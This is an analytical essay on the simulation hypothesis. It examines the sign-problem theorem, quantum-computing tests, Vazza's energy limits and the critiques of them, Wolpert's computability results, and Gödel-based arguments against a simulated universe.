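Ringel and Kovrizhin (2017), in *Quantized gravitational responses and the sign problem*, asked whether some systems have a sign problem that no redescription can remove. They studied states related to the fractional quantum Hall effect, which physicists observe in thin sheets of electrons in a strong magnetic field. In these states, ripples travel along each edge in only one direction. The "gravitational responses" in the title are mathematical properties connected with how the sheet conducts heat.

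They proved their result by contradiction. Suppose a description exists in which every weight is zero or positive. The matrix that advances the calculation by one step then contains only real numbers. The solutions of such a matrix come in mirrored pairs, so each ripple must have a partner that travels the opposite way along the same edge. The ripples in these systems have no such partners, so the description can't exist.

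The proof covers only local redescriptions, which build each new variable from a small neighbourhood of the old ones. Ringel and Kovrizhin said they had not addressed non-local methods. *Intrinsic sign problem in fermionic and bosonic chiral topological matter* (2020), which Ringel co-authored, extended the result to more systems. It did not measure how severe the sign problem was, and it suggested that researchers might be able to ease it. The 2017 preprint does not mention the simulation hypothesis.

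### How the theorem became a disproof

The press soon supplied the connection. United Press International published Hays's *We're not living in a simulation, scientists confirm* (2017). *Matrix phobia?* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2017) reproduced a news item telling readers they could relax because the physicists had shown that reality could not be a simulation on an extraterrestrial computer. Boing Boing (2017) quoted a *Cosmos* article saying that the necessary memory would require more atoms than the universe contains.

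In an October 2017 post, *Because you asked*, Aaronson listed four gaps between the theorem and the headlines, and thought any one of them was fatal to the headlines' claim. One was that Ringel and Kovrizhin had shown only that a single family of algorithms fails under local redescriptions, so some other efficient algorithm might still work.

No one could have proved that all efficient classical algorithms fail, either. Most computer scientists believe that quantum computers can solve some problems much faster than classical ones, but proving this would also settle the famous open question of whether every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory can also be solved in a reasonable amount of time. A classical computer with a reasonable amount of memory can solve any problem that a quantum computer can solve in a reasonable amount of time. If it could also solve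 all such problems in a reasonable amount of time, it could keep up with the quantum computer.

Aaronson's remaining objections would stand even if someone found that proof. The simulator could use a quantum computer, or it could use a classical one and spend a trillion years computing each second of our time, a delay we couldn't detect with any clock of ours.

Bostrom agrees about quantum hardware and adds that a simulator need not compute the physics at all. It could generate patterns realistic enough to fool us, and alter instrument readings and data files where necessary. This reply works well against Ringel and Kovrizhin's theorem, because the theorem is about calculating a material's properties, and a simulator could save effort by supplying a plausible measurement instead.

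The claim about atoms and memory is better supported than the theorem, but it is much older. Physicists already had general arguments that quantum systems are hard to simulate classically, and Aaronson found it arbitrary to single out this paper. Those arguments lead to a better test.

### A job with no known shortcut

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, people live in simulations on classical computers that imitate quantum mechanics only roughly and only when necessary. In a comment under his post, Aaronson suggested that one could see building large quantum computers as a test of whether we live in such a world. He expected the test to show that we don't. When he met Google co-founder Larry Page, this was the first reason for building quantum computers that Page wanted to discuss.

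A quantum computer stores information in qubits, each of which can be 0, 1 or a combination of both. To describe the state of several qubits exactly, one generally needs an amplitude for every possible string of zeros and ones. Two qubits have four such strings, and each extra qubit doubles the number. Fifty qubits need about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, which would fill roughly 18 million gigabytes at 16 bytes each. For 300 qubits the number is:

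2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰

That is about 20 billion amplitudes for every atom in the observable universe.

A simulator doesn't always need to store every amplitude. If the qubits are not entangled, two per qubit are enough, and there are fast methods for some entangled states. A classical computer can also save memory by working through the possible histories of the calculation one at a time and adding up their amplitudes. But the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of operations, so this takes an impossible amount of time. The test is therefore aimed at a classical substrate that saves both memory and time.

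The weakest part of the rendering-on-demand idea is how the simulator would do it. *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) reports an objection by Sabine Hossenfelder, who asks what algorithm could recognise conscious observers, work out what they intend to look at, and fill in the details without a visible inconsistency. She compares the task to climate modelling, where processes too small for the model to include still affect the weather on large scales, and scientists can approximate them only because they have real observations to check against. Bostrom would leave the task to a superintelligent AI, which might well manage it for distant trees and the insides of rocks. The output of a quantum computer would be harder to fill in, because it can depend on all the amplitudes at once and a plausible guess will usually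 be wrong.

### How would anyone know that the answer was right?

A simulator that guesses a result risks being caught only if someone can check it. In December 2024 Google announced that its Willow chip had sampled from the outputs of a random circuit in under five minutes, a task that Google estimated would take a leading supercomputer 10²⁵ years. Nobody could check the hardest samples directly, so the researchers extrapolated from easier circuits that ordinary computers could simulate. A simulator could have returned random strings with suitable statistics in place of the hardest circuits' real output.

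Google's Quantum Echoes experiment of October 2025 was easier to check because another good quantum computer should reproduce its result. Using 65 of Willow's qubits, the team ran a sequence of operations forwards, disturbed one qubit, ran the sequence backwards and measured how far the disturbance had spread. Google estimated that its chip was about 13,000 times faster than a leading supercomputer. The researchers also compared the chip's results with classical calculations for smaller circuits. A second quantum computer could reveal errors in the first, but it couldn't reveal a simulator that gave both the same false result.

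Such estimates depend on the best classical methods known at the time. In 2019 Google said that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years to match its Sycamore chip, but within two years other researchers completed the same task on ordinary processors in about 15 hours. A simulator might know even better methods.

In September 2025, a month before the Quantum Echoes announcement, Kretschmer, Aaronson and colleagues avoided this problem with a much smaller task, which they performed with 12 qubits. They proved that any classical method with the same success needs at least 62 bits of memory. The proof doesn't rely on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard, and 12 qubits are few enough for an ordinary computer to score the answers. The result is evidence that the exponential demand on classical resources is real, but at a size any simulator could easily handle. The larger experiments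 reach sizes that would strain a simulator, but they rely on assumptions about classical algorithms.

A better test would use a problem whose answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as splitting a large number into its prime factors. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could do this quickly, and anyone can check the result by multiplying the factors. If people had made the number by multiplying two primes, the simulator could look up the primes in its records of what they did. The experimenters should use a number that nobody constructed, such as the first 600 digits of π. To fake the result, the simulator would have to find the factors anyway or interfere with everyone's arithmetic. It might also know a fast classical way to factor numbers, since nobody has proved that there isn't one.

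Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has a 50% credence that we are simulated and a 20% credence that, if we are, the simulator uses low-effort classical methods. Suppose also that a large quantum computer would have a 1% chance of passing such a test under those methods and would certainly pass otherwise. A pass is then 0.802 times as likely if we are simulated as if we are not (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.01). After a pass, the person's credence in a simulation falls to about 44.5%, and the share of that credence given to low-effort classical methods falls from 20% to about 0.25%. A pass is not evidence against simulators with quantum hardware, or with classical hardware and plenty of time.

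An unexplained failure would be more interesting. If quantum computers made from ions, photons and superconducting circuits all stopped working at about the same number of entangled qubits, the cause could be a substrate with limited resources or a new law of physics that limits entanglement. Most physicists would look for the new law first.

### Overloading the computer

A cruder way to exploit the simulator's limited resources is to use them up. In *Could We Force the Universe to Crash?* (Scientific American, 2020), Scharf proposed that we build a simulated world whose inhabitants build their own simulated worlds, and so on. A program that keeps calling itself in this way can run out of memory and crash. He wrote that we might notice a reboot, or have a few microseconds of triumph before our simulation ended.

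But all the nested worlds would run on our computers. An unlimited chain would exhaust their memory and crash them, just as a stack of virtual machines fails when the physical machine runs out of memory. The computer simulating us would have no extra work to do if it was already calculating the behaviour of every atom in our machines, because a memory chip has the same number of atoms whatever data it holds.

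A simulator that renders on demand is more vulnerable to overload. It can render an idle chip as a grey rectangle, but it has to get the results right when the chip is working. Even then, slow processing would only make our world run slower as seen from outside, which we could not detect. The overload would have to exhaust memory, and we have no idea how much memory there is.

Scharf expects that simulators would have thought of this. They might make it mysteriously impossible for us to create simulated universes, however powerful our computers became, and he suggests that such a failure could itself be a sign that we are simulated. They might instead feed us results from other simulations and let us believe we were running our own. Bostrom thinks they could intervene when a civilisation began to use too much computing power, or end the simulation, though not necessarily the lives of the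 people in it. He says most civilisations may then be simulated ones that never run simulations themselves, unless the outermost world allows unlimited computation.

Neukart and colleagues argue that if a computer obeys the same laws as the universe it simulates and is smaller than that universe, the simulation will become more complex as disorder increases and eventually exhaust the computer. Any simulations running inside that one would then stop too. They suggest building a chain of simple nested simulations and watching for patterns that we might also find in our own universe. We could learn a lot about the simulations we build this way, but we would learn about our own substrate only if the outer world had laws like ours. The energy such a computer would need also depends on the outer world's laws.

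### Could a successful test end the world?

In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2020), the philosopher Preston Greene argues that people should take seriously the risk of the world ending, which Scharf treats as a joke. Suppose that simulators want to learn how unsimulated civilisations develop. If an experiment convinced us that we were simulated, our history would begin to differ from that of any unsimulated civilisation. The simulation would then lose its value to the simulators, who might switch it off.

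Slate Star Codex's blog post *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019), a response to an earlier version of the argument in the New York Times, argues that the simulators could react to our discovery only if they had a monitor watching us, and that we should expect such a monitor anyway. The reply can be extended: simulators who watched us closely enough to notice a successful test could usually see it coming, and they would lose less by falsifying one result than by ending the simulation. This reduces the danger, but doesn't remove it if they object to interfering with their own experiment.

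Bostrom thinks we should probably not perform a test that would clearly show whether we live in a simulation. He also doubts that anyone can design one, because the simulators could fake the outcome. He compares trying to hack the simulation to banging two rocks together in the hope of a nuclear explosion. The attempt is foolish because it can't work, and it would be more foolish if it could. He sees no such danger in his own argument, since simulated and unsimulated civilisations would both think of it and draw the same conclusions.

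By the same reasoning, many experiments are safe. An unsimulated civilisation would also observe cosmic rays and build quantum computers, so doing these things doesn't make our history unusual. Only a positive result would, and giving up quantum computing to avoid one might make our history less typical than carrying on would. Greene's argument also depends on the simulators' motives. Scharf suggests that they may have created us to find out whether they themselves are simulated, in which case they would be waiting for us to run the tests.

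## 2025 and 2026: Energy limits on simulating a world

The proposals for detecting a simulator's shortcuts assume that computing a world in full would take too many resources. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), Franco Vazza, an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna, tried to calculate how much memory, energy and time a computer would need to simulate our universe if the simulators' universe had the same physics. He concluded that no universe with our physics could simulate ours, or even a coarse version of the Earth.

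### The price of a bit

Vazza combined two physical limits. One is the most information that a region can hold, which Jacob Bekenstein derived from the theory of black holes. If a system has energy E and fits inside a sphere of radius R, the number of bits needed to describe it completely is at most:

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and c is the speed of light.

The other limit, usually credited to Rolf Landauer, is the minimum energy a computer needs to erase a bit. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0, so the memory becomes more orderly. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder can't decrease, so the computer has to release heat into its surroundings. The minimum heat is kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings.

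For the Earth, E is the energy equivalent of the planet's whole mass, about 5.5 × 10⁴⁸ ergs (ten million ergs make a joule), and R is 6.4 × 10⁸ centimetres. Vazza set T at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the cosmic microwave background. This gives:

information ≈ 10⁷⁵ bits

energy to erase one bit ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ ergs

energy to erase them all ≈ 2.6 × 10⁵⁹ ergs

Vazza's equations agree, although his summary table lists the energy as 3.0 × 10⁵⁹ ergs. The simulators would have to convert about half of a globular cluster, a dense ball of several hundred thousand stars, into energy to get that much. Vazza argues that they would need roughly the same amount again at every time step, so a million steps would use up the equivalent of the Milky Way.

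He applied the same method to three cases:

| Simulated world | Smallest detail | Bits | Energy to erase them once | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ ergs | 3 × 10³⁰ times the energy in the visible universe |
| Earth, full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁵⁹ ergs | half a globular cluster |
| Earth, low detail | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10³⁵ ergs | the Sun's output for two minutes |

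### The coarsest Earth

In the first two cases, the simulation resolves detail down to the Planck length, which is far smaller than anything experiments can probe. For the third case, Vazza looked for the coarsest simulation that would still agree with our experiments. A particle's wavelength gets shorter as its energy rises, and he assumed that a simulation must resolve the wavelength of every particle we detect.

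The Large Hadron Collider probes distances of about 10⁻¹⁶ centimetres, and cosmic rays probe much smaller ones, but only inside a ring 27 kilometres in circumference and in the atmosphere, respectively. The simulators could therefore use a coarser resolution for the rest of the planet. Vazza argues that neutrinos rule this out because they interact so weakly with matter that they can cross the whole planet. For the entire Earth, he used a resolution of 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ centimetres, the wavelength of the most energetic neutrino on record, which had an energy of roughly 10¹⁷ electronvolts (eV).

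To get the number of bits, Vazza multiplied the full-detail figure by the squared ratio of the Planck length to the neutrino's wavelength. This step is doubtful, because Bekenstein's formula contains no Planck length to replace. An ordinary grid with cells as wide as the neutrino's wavelength would need about 6 × 10⁸⁹ cells, so his 1.7 × 10⁵¹ bits is not the number of bits any known method would need.

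Vazza accepts that an advanced civilisation might find two minutes' worth of sunlight to start such a simulation. His case against it depends on speed. Light crosses the neutrino's wavelength in 4.1 × 10⁻³² seconds, so he requires about 2.4 × 10³¹ time steps for each simulated second. For the computer he chose a black hole, which Seth Lloyd had analysed in 2000 as the fastest computer that physics allows. A black hole just large enough to hold the data would have a radius of 1.3 nanometres and could perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on each bit. One simulated second would then take:

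2.4 × 10³¹ / (8 × 10¹⁵) = 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 100 million years

Matter falling into the black hole could heat it and speed it up, which would reduce this to 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds. That is about 1.3 million years, although the paper gives 14 million. More processors wouldn't help, because each would have a smaller share of the energy and run more slowly. The same limit would apply to a quantum computer.

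Vazza also considered the case where neutrinos don't need such short time steps. The shortest interval measured in a laboratory, about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, would then set the time step. At his processing rates, simulating one second would take between three minutes and three and a half hours. The short time steps that neutrinos require are therefore the main reason the simulation is impossible.

### What neutrinos require

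*KM3-230213A* (Distefano, 2026) explains that the record-breaking neutrino reached a detector in the sea off Sicily almost horizontally. It came from 0.6 degrees above the horizon, so it did not cross the planet, though it passed through matter equivalent to about 300 kilometres of water. The Earth is largely opaque to neutrinos at such high energies, so they can't set the resolution needed to simulate its deep interior.

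Less energetic neutrinos do pass through the Earth. *Measurement of the neutrino cross section across the TeV scale* (2026) uses neutrinos with energies of up to 4 × 10¹³ eV that reached the IceCube detector at the South Pole from below. At that energy, a neutrino travels on average about the Earth's diameter before it interacts. Its wavelength is 2,500 times longer than the one Vazza used. In his formulas, the number of bits and the computing time both fall with the square of that factor, to about 3 × 10⁴⁴ bits and 15 years per simulated second. These figures are rough, since more energetic neutrinos can cross shorter stretches of the planet. A Jupiter-sized computer that Anders Sandberg designed on paper in 1999 could store that many bits, since Vazza cites its capacity as about 10⁴⁷ bits, but it would be far slower than a black hole.

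Even this estimate assumes that a simulation has to track neutrinos on a grid as fine as their wavelength. The physicists behind the IceCube measurement had to predict what the detector would record, and they did it without dividing the planet into such cells. In the simplest version of the calculation, the share of neutrinos that survive a journey of length L is:

e^(−L/ℓ)

where ℓ is the average distance a neutrino travels before it interacts. The full version also follows neutrinos that lose energy on the way. The physicists compared its predictions with 305,735 recorded events. Simulators could use the same equations to decide how often neutrinos should arrive, pick individual arrivals at random and generate the detector's readings. Nobody can check the route that a single neutrino took through the rock.

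Apart from neutrinos, the main evidence about the deep interior comes from earthquake waves, which Vazza says resolve details of about 100 kilometres. At that resolution, the whole Earth would fit into about a million cells. The surface would need much more detail, but comparing this figure with 10⁵¹ bits shows how much of the information describes places that nobody observes.

Vazza concedes in a footnote that the simulators could feed astrophysicists fake data with a modest amount of extra computing. He doesn't explain why they couldn't fake the neutrino data too.

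### Do the bits have to be erased?

Vazza estimates that a black hole with a third of the Sun's mass could store the 10⁷⁵ bits of the fully detailed Earth. His energy requirement reaches a galactic scale because he assumes that the computer erases all of these bits at every step. Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle carry out any calculation reversibly, without erasing anything.

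Vazza mentions reversible computing but says that some erasure is unavoidable. One of his examples is the AND operation, which gives 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. A result of 0 could come from three pairs of inputs, so an ordinary circuit that keeps only the result loses information. But in 1980 Tommaso Toffoli described a circuit element that keeps both inputs alongside the result, so it loses nothing.

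Vazza's other example, error correction, is a better objection. A computer that repairs its mistakes builds up a record of them, which it must eventually erase to reuse the memory. Erasing the record takes energy, but the amount depends on how many errors occur, and there is no reason to expect one for every bit at every step. Reversible computing also takes extra memory or time, so it doesn't make a fully detailed Earth practical. But it does mean that a simulator could use less energy than Vazza calculates, because those figures assume a wasteful way of computing.

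The long running times don't rule out a simulation either, since the inhabitants' clocks would slow down with everything else. Vazza calculates that his tiny black hole would last at least 10³⁵ seconds before it evaporated. At his slower rate, 5,000 years of simulated history would take about 5 × 10²⁶ seconds, so the computer could finish long before then. The simulators would still have to wait about a billion times the present age of the universe, which matters to Bostrom's argument because few civilisations would run many simulations at that speed.

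### Simulators with different physics

Vazza's limits apply only if the outer universe resembles ours. To see how different it would have to be, he generated a million hypothetical universes with the same laws but different constants, including the strength of gravity, the speed of light and Planck's constant, each of which could vary over 20 orders of magnitude. He counted a universe as suitable if its inhabitants could run the low-detail Earth simulation in real time on about the power of one nuclear reactor, after adjusting the speed and power requirements for that universe's age and particle masses. Many universes passed, but their constants differed from ours by orders of magnitude. He didn't examine whether such universes could contain life.

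Vazza thinks we can say nothing if the outer universe's laws are entirely different from ours. He imagines conscious creatures in the game *Pac-Man* who measure energy in Power Pellets, the dots that the player eats. They might discover that their world is grainy and guess correctly that it is simulated, but they could never work out that the outer universe has gravity or a third dimension. Similarly, if Emmy proved that no computer in a universe like hers could run her world, she would have to conclude either that her world isn't simulated or that the outer universe is unlike hers, and she couldn't tell which from the calculation.

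Bostrom also points out that the outer universe might allow much more powerful computers, but he doesn't need that assumption if a convincing simulation can leave out most of the world.

### Edge and Brown's objection

Bostrom had already written in 2003 that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level was obviously infeasible without radically new physics. He proposed that simulators leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, compress distant stars and fill in other small details as needed. In his 2025 reply, he says that Vazza and other critics who assume a comprehensive simulation miss the point. Even if comprehensive simulations were possible, he adds, we would probably not be in one, because the same computing power could run a far larger number of simplified ones.

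Edge and Brown (2026) made this case in a commentary on Vazza's paper, published in the same journal, *Frontiers in Physics*. Their essay *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* explains their reasoning. They think that Vazza's three conclusions are probably correct, but that he has refuted only the idea that a computer with our physics calculates everything everywhere. They argue that simulators need to produce only the experiences of conscious beings, and that the world has to be consistent only where someone investigates it.

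They suggest that experience may take few resources to simulate, and cite an estimate by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister that people process only about 10 bits per second when they perceive, decide and act. For eight billion people, that would be 80 billion bits per second. This figure is a poor guide to the resources needed to simulate a world, because it measures how much information people use, not how much computing it takes to produce a mind or to decide what that mind should see. People can also choose which part of a scene to look at, so the simulators must have the view for each choice ready or produce it immediately.

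Vazza had anticipated the general objection in his paper. He granted that physics can't rule out a simulation of a single mind in which everything else is a hallucination. But he argued that if several people share a world, their experiences have to agree. Once those people do physics experiments, he said, the simulators need a model of the Earth detailed at very small scales, and the energy required rises again. Edge and Brown reply that he asserts this without showing it. In a social media post in April 2026, Vazza joked that he had been wrong, then said he stood by his result. He wrote that he had tested the versions physics can test, and had said openly that it can't test a single-mind simulation or one run in an entirely different universe.

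Edge and Brown are right that the paper contains no calculation of this rise in energy use. To keep observers in agreement, the simulators must track what each observer has seen, but they don't necessarily have to compute every particle in between. The neutrino calculations are a good example, because thousands of scientists can share the results of a model that doesn't represent the rock in detail. But Vazza is right that keeping observers consistent takes energy, and Edge and Brown don't calculate how much either.

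Perrella, D'Amore and Maffettone (2026) tried to describe the saving in a paper whose title adds "from a Biological Point of View" to Vazza's. They compare a simulator to the human immune system, which can make about 10¹⁵ different receptors for recognising infections but might use only about a million kinds of cell, or one in a billion, against any one infection. If the same share applied to Vazza's low-detail Earth, a simulated second would take about a month instead of 100 million years. They admit they can't estimate the share for a universe. Their definition of an observer could also remove the saving, because it includes any physical system that interacts with another, even a single particle, and particles inside the Earth interact all the time.

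### Pricing the cheapest convincing world

To settle the dispute, someone would have to estimate the fewest operations needed to simulate a world that could have produced the results of every experiment people have actually done. Existing estimates are far apart. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that simulating all the human minds in history would take at most about 10³⁶ operations. Vazza's low-detail Earth needs about 4 × 10⁸² operations for a single second. Simulating a world that matches every past experiment must take more operations than simulating the minds alone, but nobody has shown how many more.

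One could begin by listing kinds of experiment and looking for the program that would reproduce each one's results with the least computation. Neutrino experiments seem to need little. Ordinary computers are more demanding, as Bostrom noted in 2003, because people can check their answers. But the simulators could run the same program on their own hardware without simulating the atoms in our chips, so this needn't take much more computation than the program itself. Large quantum computers might take far more, at least on classical hardware.

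Making the results agree with one another is harder. The neutrino that reached Sicily set off 3,672 light sensors, and the times they recorded had to fit a particle moving in a straight line. Physicists also compared the event with data from IceCube and the Pierre Auger Observatory, which had recorded nothing similar. Distefano describes the mismatch as a moderate tension, which a short-lived source might explain. Simulators who invented the event would have had to produce sensor readings that held up under these checks and any later analysis of the stored data.

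People can already do this on a small scale. In September 2010, a few members of the teams running the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors secretly added a fake signal to the data to test their colleagues. The analysts knew such tests were possible, but they studied the signal for about six months and drafted a paper before they learned it was fake. The signal had to match the expected shape of a gravitational wave and appear in separate detectors at the right times, but nobody had to simulate the colliding objects atom by atom.

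More examples like this would lower the estimated energy needed to simulate a convincing world. To support Vazza's position, someone would have to find an experiment whose results no low-energy program could imitate. That is harder to establish, because failing to find such a program doesn't prove that none exists. For now, his calculation is good evidence against simulators with our physics who compute the whole Earth in fine detail. If someone has a 50% credence that we are simulated and assigns a tenth of it to such simulators, ruling them out completely would lower that credence only to about 47%.

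## 2024 to 2026: What computability theory allows and forbids

Vazza's objection to a simulated universe depends on how much energy and time the computer would need. Computability theory is instead about what a computer could do with unlimited time and memory. If a task is impossible even then, a bigger or faster machine of the same kind can't do it either. Wolpert (2024) used the theory in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* to work out which universes could simulate which others.

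Computability theory describes computers as Turing machines, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, by following a finite table of rules. Given enough time, it can run any program that a laptop can. Because each table is finite, all the machines can be numbered, and a universal machine can simulate any other when given its number. A function is computable if some Turing machine halts with the right value on every input. Turing proved that some functions are not computable. For example, no machine can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt.

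### A universe that contains a computer

Wolpert divides a universe into a computer and its environment, and treats time as a series of steps. Write w for the state of the environment and n for the contents of the computer's memory. The laws of the universe are then a function g, which takes a starting state and gives the state after t steps:

g(t, w₀, n₀) = (wₜ, nₜ)

The universe satisfies the physical Church-Turing thesis if g is computable. It satisfies the reverse thesis if its computer can run every Turing machine. This means that for any machine and any input on which it halts, there is a way to set up the universe so that the computer's memory eventually holds the machine's output. A universe of motionless rocks would satisfy the first thesis but not the second, because nobody could build a computer there.

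Universe A simulates universe B if, for every starting state of B and every length of time, A can be set up so that its computer halts with its memory containing B's complete state after that time. By Wolpert's simulation lemma, any universe satisfying the reverse thesis can simulate any universe satisfying the thesis. This is because B's laws are computable, so some Turing machine computes them, and A's computer can run every Turing machine.

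The lemma gives a condition under which a universe can be simulated, but not the probability that anyone does it. Wolpert's work offers no experimental tests or predictions, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025). He also leaves aside whether our physics allows the computer he describes. Its memory must be able to grow without limit, which Bekenstein's bound rules out for any region of fixed size and energy.

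### A universe that simulates itself

If one universe satisfies both theses, it can apparently simulate itself. But its computer would then have to simulate a universe containing that same computer, which would be running the same simulation, and so on. A program that contained a complete copy of itself would never end.

Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem removes this difficulty. A program doesn't need to contain its own text if it contains instructions for rebuilding it. The following English sentence does this:

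Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole sentence, even though the sentence contains only one copy of the phrase and directions for writing the rest.

Kleene's theorem generalizes this trick. For any computable rule Q that takes an input x and the number of a program, some program e gives Q(x, e) when run on x, so e can use its own number as data. To prove this, let S(t) be the number of the program that takes an input x and runs program t on the pair (t, x). Some program k takes a pair (t, x) and computes Q(x, S(t)). Program S(k) then takes x and runs k on the pair (k, x), which gives Q(x, S(k)), so S(k) is the required e.

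Wolpert chooses a length of time Δt and lets Q be the laws of the universe over that time. The theorem then supplies a program n* for which:

output of n* on input w₀ = g(Δt, w₀, n*)

The right side is the state, at time Δt, of a universe whose computer started with n* in its memory. So if the computer starts with n* and reads in the state of its environment, it will halt with the state of the whole universe at time Δt, including the computer's own state. This result, the self-simulation lemma, needs a slightly stronger reverse thesis, in which the computer's starting memory is just the program and the environment supplies the input. Each Δt generally needs a different n*, but an algorithm can construct it.

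This is less dramatic than it sounds, because the computer can't finish by time Δt. If it did, it would have halted, and its memory at Δt would still hold the answer. But the answer has to include everything in memory at Δt as well as the state of the environment. If the memory held 1,000 bits, the answer would need at least 1,001, so it wouldn't fit. The computer therefore finishes after Δt, when the state it reports is already in the past.

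Wolpert describes a program that takes advantage of this. It counts up to Δt without simulating anything, then calculates what has happened to the environment and adds a record of its own memory at Δt. He concedes that one might call this mild cheating, but it satisfies his definition. More elaborate programs can calculate a series of the universe's past states as they run. Each simulated computer still lags behind the one simulating it, so only a finite number of levels can have started by any moment.

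For computers with unlimited time and memory, Wolpert's lemma disproves some writers' argument that each simulation inside another must be less powerful than the one above it, so the chain must end. The lemma doesn't affect the version of the argument by Neukart and colleagues, in which a finite computer runs out of room. Wolpert's lemmas describe universes without quantum mechanics, and he leaves open whether the no-cloning theorem, which forbids copying an unknown quantum state, would prevent exact self-simulation in ours.

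### Which questions are undecidable?

Rice's theorem extends Turing's result about halting. Take any property of the function that a program computes, such as always giving an even number, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. Because a program can express the laws of a universe, Wolpert concludes that no algorithm can answer any of these questions in every case:

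- Can a particular universe A simulate a given universe?
- Can a given universe simulate a particular universe B?
- Does a given universe satisfy the reverse thesis?
- Can a given universe simulate itself?
- Can a given universe simulate a different one that can simulate it in return?
- If a universe can simulate itself up to a certain time with a given family of programs, will those programs fail for some later time?

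Some of this is the halting problem in another form. If A satisfies the reverse thesis, the simulation lemma guarantees that A can simulate every universe with computable laws. But no algorithm can decide whether a given program defines such laws, because a program that runs forever on some state never outputs the next state.

All these questions are about what universes can simulate, not whether someone is simulating ours. A problem is undecidable only if it covers infinitely many cases. For a single yes-or-no question, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which.

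People can often settle a single case of an undecidable problem. For example, they can see that a program will halt if all it does is print "hello", even though no algorithm solves the halting problem in general. Similarly, Emmy can learn something from a shopkeeper with a placeholder name without an algorithm that classifies every possible universe. Rice's theorem rules out such an algorithm, but it doesn't imply that the likelihood ratio for that name is 1.

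Wolpert suggests that our universe might be simulating itself accurately only until some future date, when the simulating and simulated versions of us would begin to differ. He says we can never be sure this isn't happening. Rice's theorem alone doesn't establish this claim, because it doesn't rule out a proof about our particular universe. We would need to know our universe's laws to attempt such a proof, and not knowing them is a separate obstacle from undecidability.

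### Simulators who lose the key

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. Decrypting the result with the key gives the same answer as processing the original data. Wolpert imagines simulators who run our universe under this encryption and then lose the key. The simulation would remain accurate, but the simulators could not read it without an enormous amount of computation. Our laws of physics would look like random noise to them, and we would notice nothing unusual.

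Without the key, these simulators couldn't follow Bostrom's suggestion of editing the memories of people who notice an anomaly. They also couldn't save computation by rendering on demand, because a computer that can't read its data can't detect where anyone is looking. But encryption would not remove rounding errors or the effects of a grid, because the decrypted result would contain the same errors as an unencrypted simulation. Emmy might therefore find evidence of a grid even in an encrypted world that its simulators could no longer inspect.

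### Can every universe be equally likely?

An argument that counts universes has to divide a total probability of 1 among them. Wolpert points out that there are infinitely many universes of the kind he describes, even counting only those with computable laws and finite environments. They can be put in an endless list, but they can't all have the same probability. If each has a probability of zero, the total is zero, and if each has a probability of one in a trillion, the first two trillion already add up to 2.

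This rules out treating all possible universes as equally likely, but it barely weakens Bostrom's argument. His indifference principle divides credence among people with similar experiences, and there may be only finitely many of them. Kipping also avoids the problem, because he divides his credence equally between two hypotheses. One can still give the universes on an infinite list unequal probabilities, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but the total probability of the simulated ones then depends on the order of the list, which counting can't determine.

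Self-simulation creates a different problem for counting. If we were simulating ourselves, we would be both the simulators and the simulated, and Wolpert asks how many of the nested copies we should count. He thinks this may make it impossible to assign a probability to our being simulated. That seems too strong, because the possibility of self-simulation adds no copies to the count, and even if someone ran a self-simulation, there would be only finitely many copies at any moment.

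*Algorithmic idealism* applies universal induction, the kind of reasoning behind Solomonoff's method, to the agent's own information instead of counting observers. It implies that people should never bet on being Boltzmann brains, brains that form briefly through random fluctuations, however many the universe contains. If that is right, a large number of simulated people would not by itself make it likely that we are among them. Support for the theory has to come mainly from its success in ordinary cases, because only the person concerned could check some of its more exotic predictions.

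### From Gödel to a universe that no computer can run

Wolpert's simulation lemma covers only universes with computable laws. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that ours is not one of them. They start from the hope that physicists will find a complete theory of quantum gravity consisting of a finite set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems. Spacetime itself would follow from the axioms. The theory would have to be consistent and able to express arithmetic.

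Kurt Gödel proved that every such system leaves some true statements unprovable and can't prove its own consistency. Alfred Tarski proved that no such system can define truth for its own statements. Gregory Chaitin proved a limit involving the complexity of a string of symbols, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For each system, there is a number such that the system can't prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it.

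Faizal and colleagues infer that no algorithm can derive some physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. To account for these facts, they add a truth predicate, T(x), which marks statements as true without an algorithm to derive them. They say that T(x) would be "actualized in nature", just as the curved geometry of general relativity is. Since a simulation is an algorithm, it would leave out whatever T(x) adds, so they conclude that the simulation hypothesis is logically impossible.

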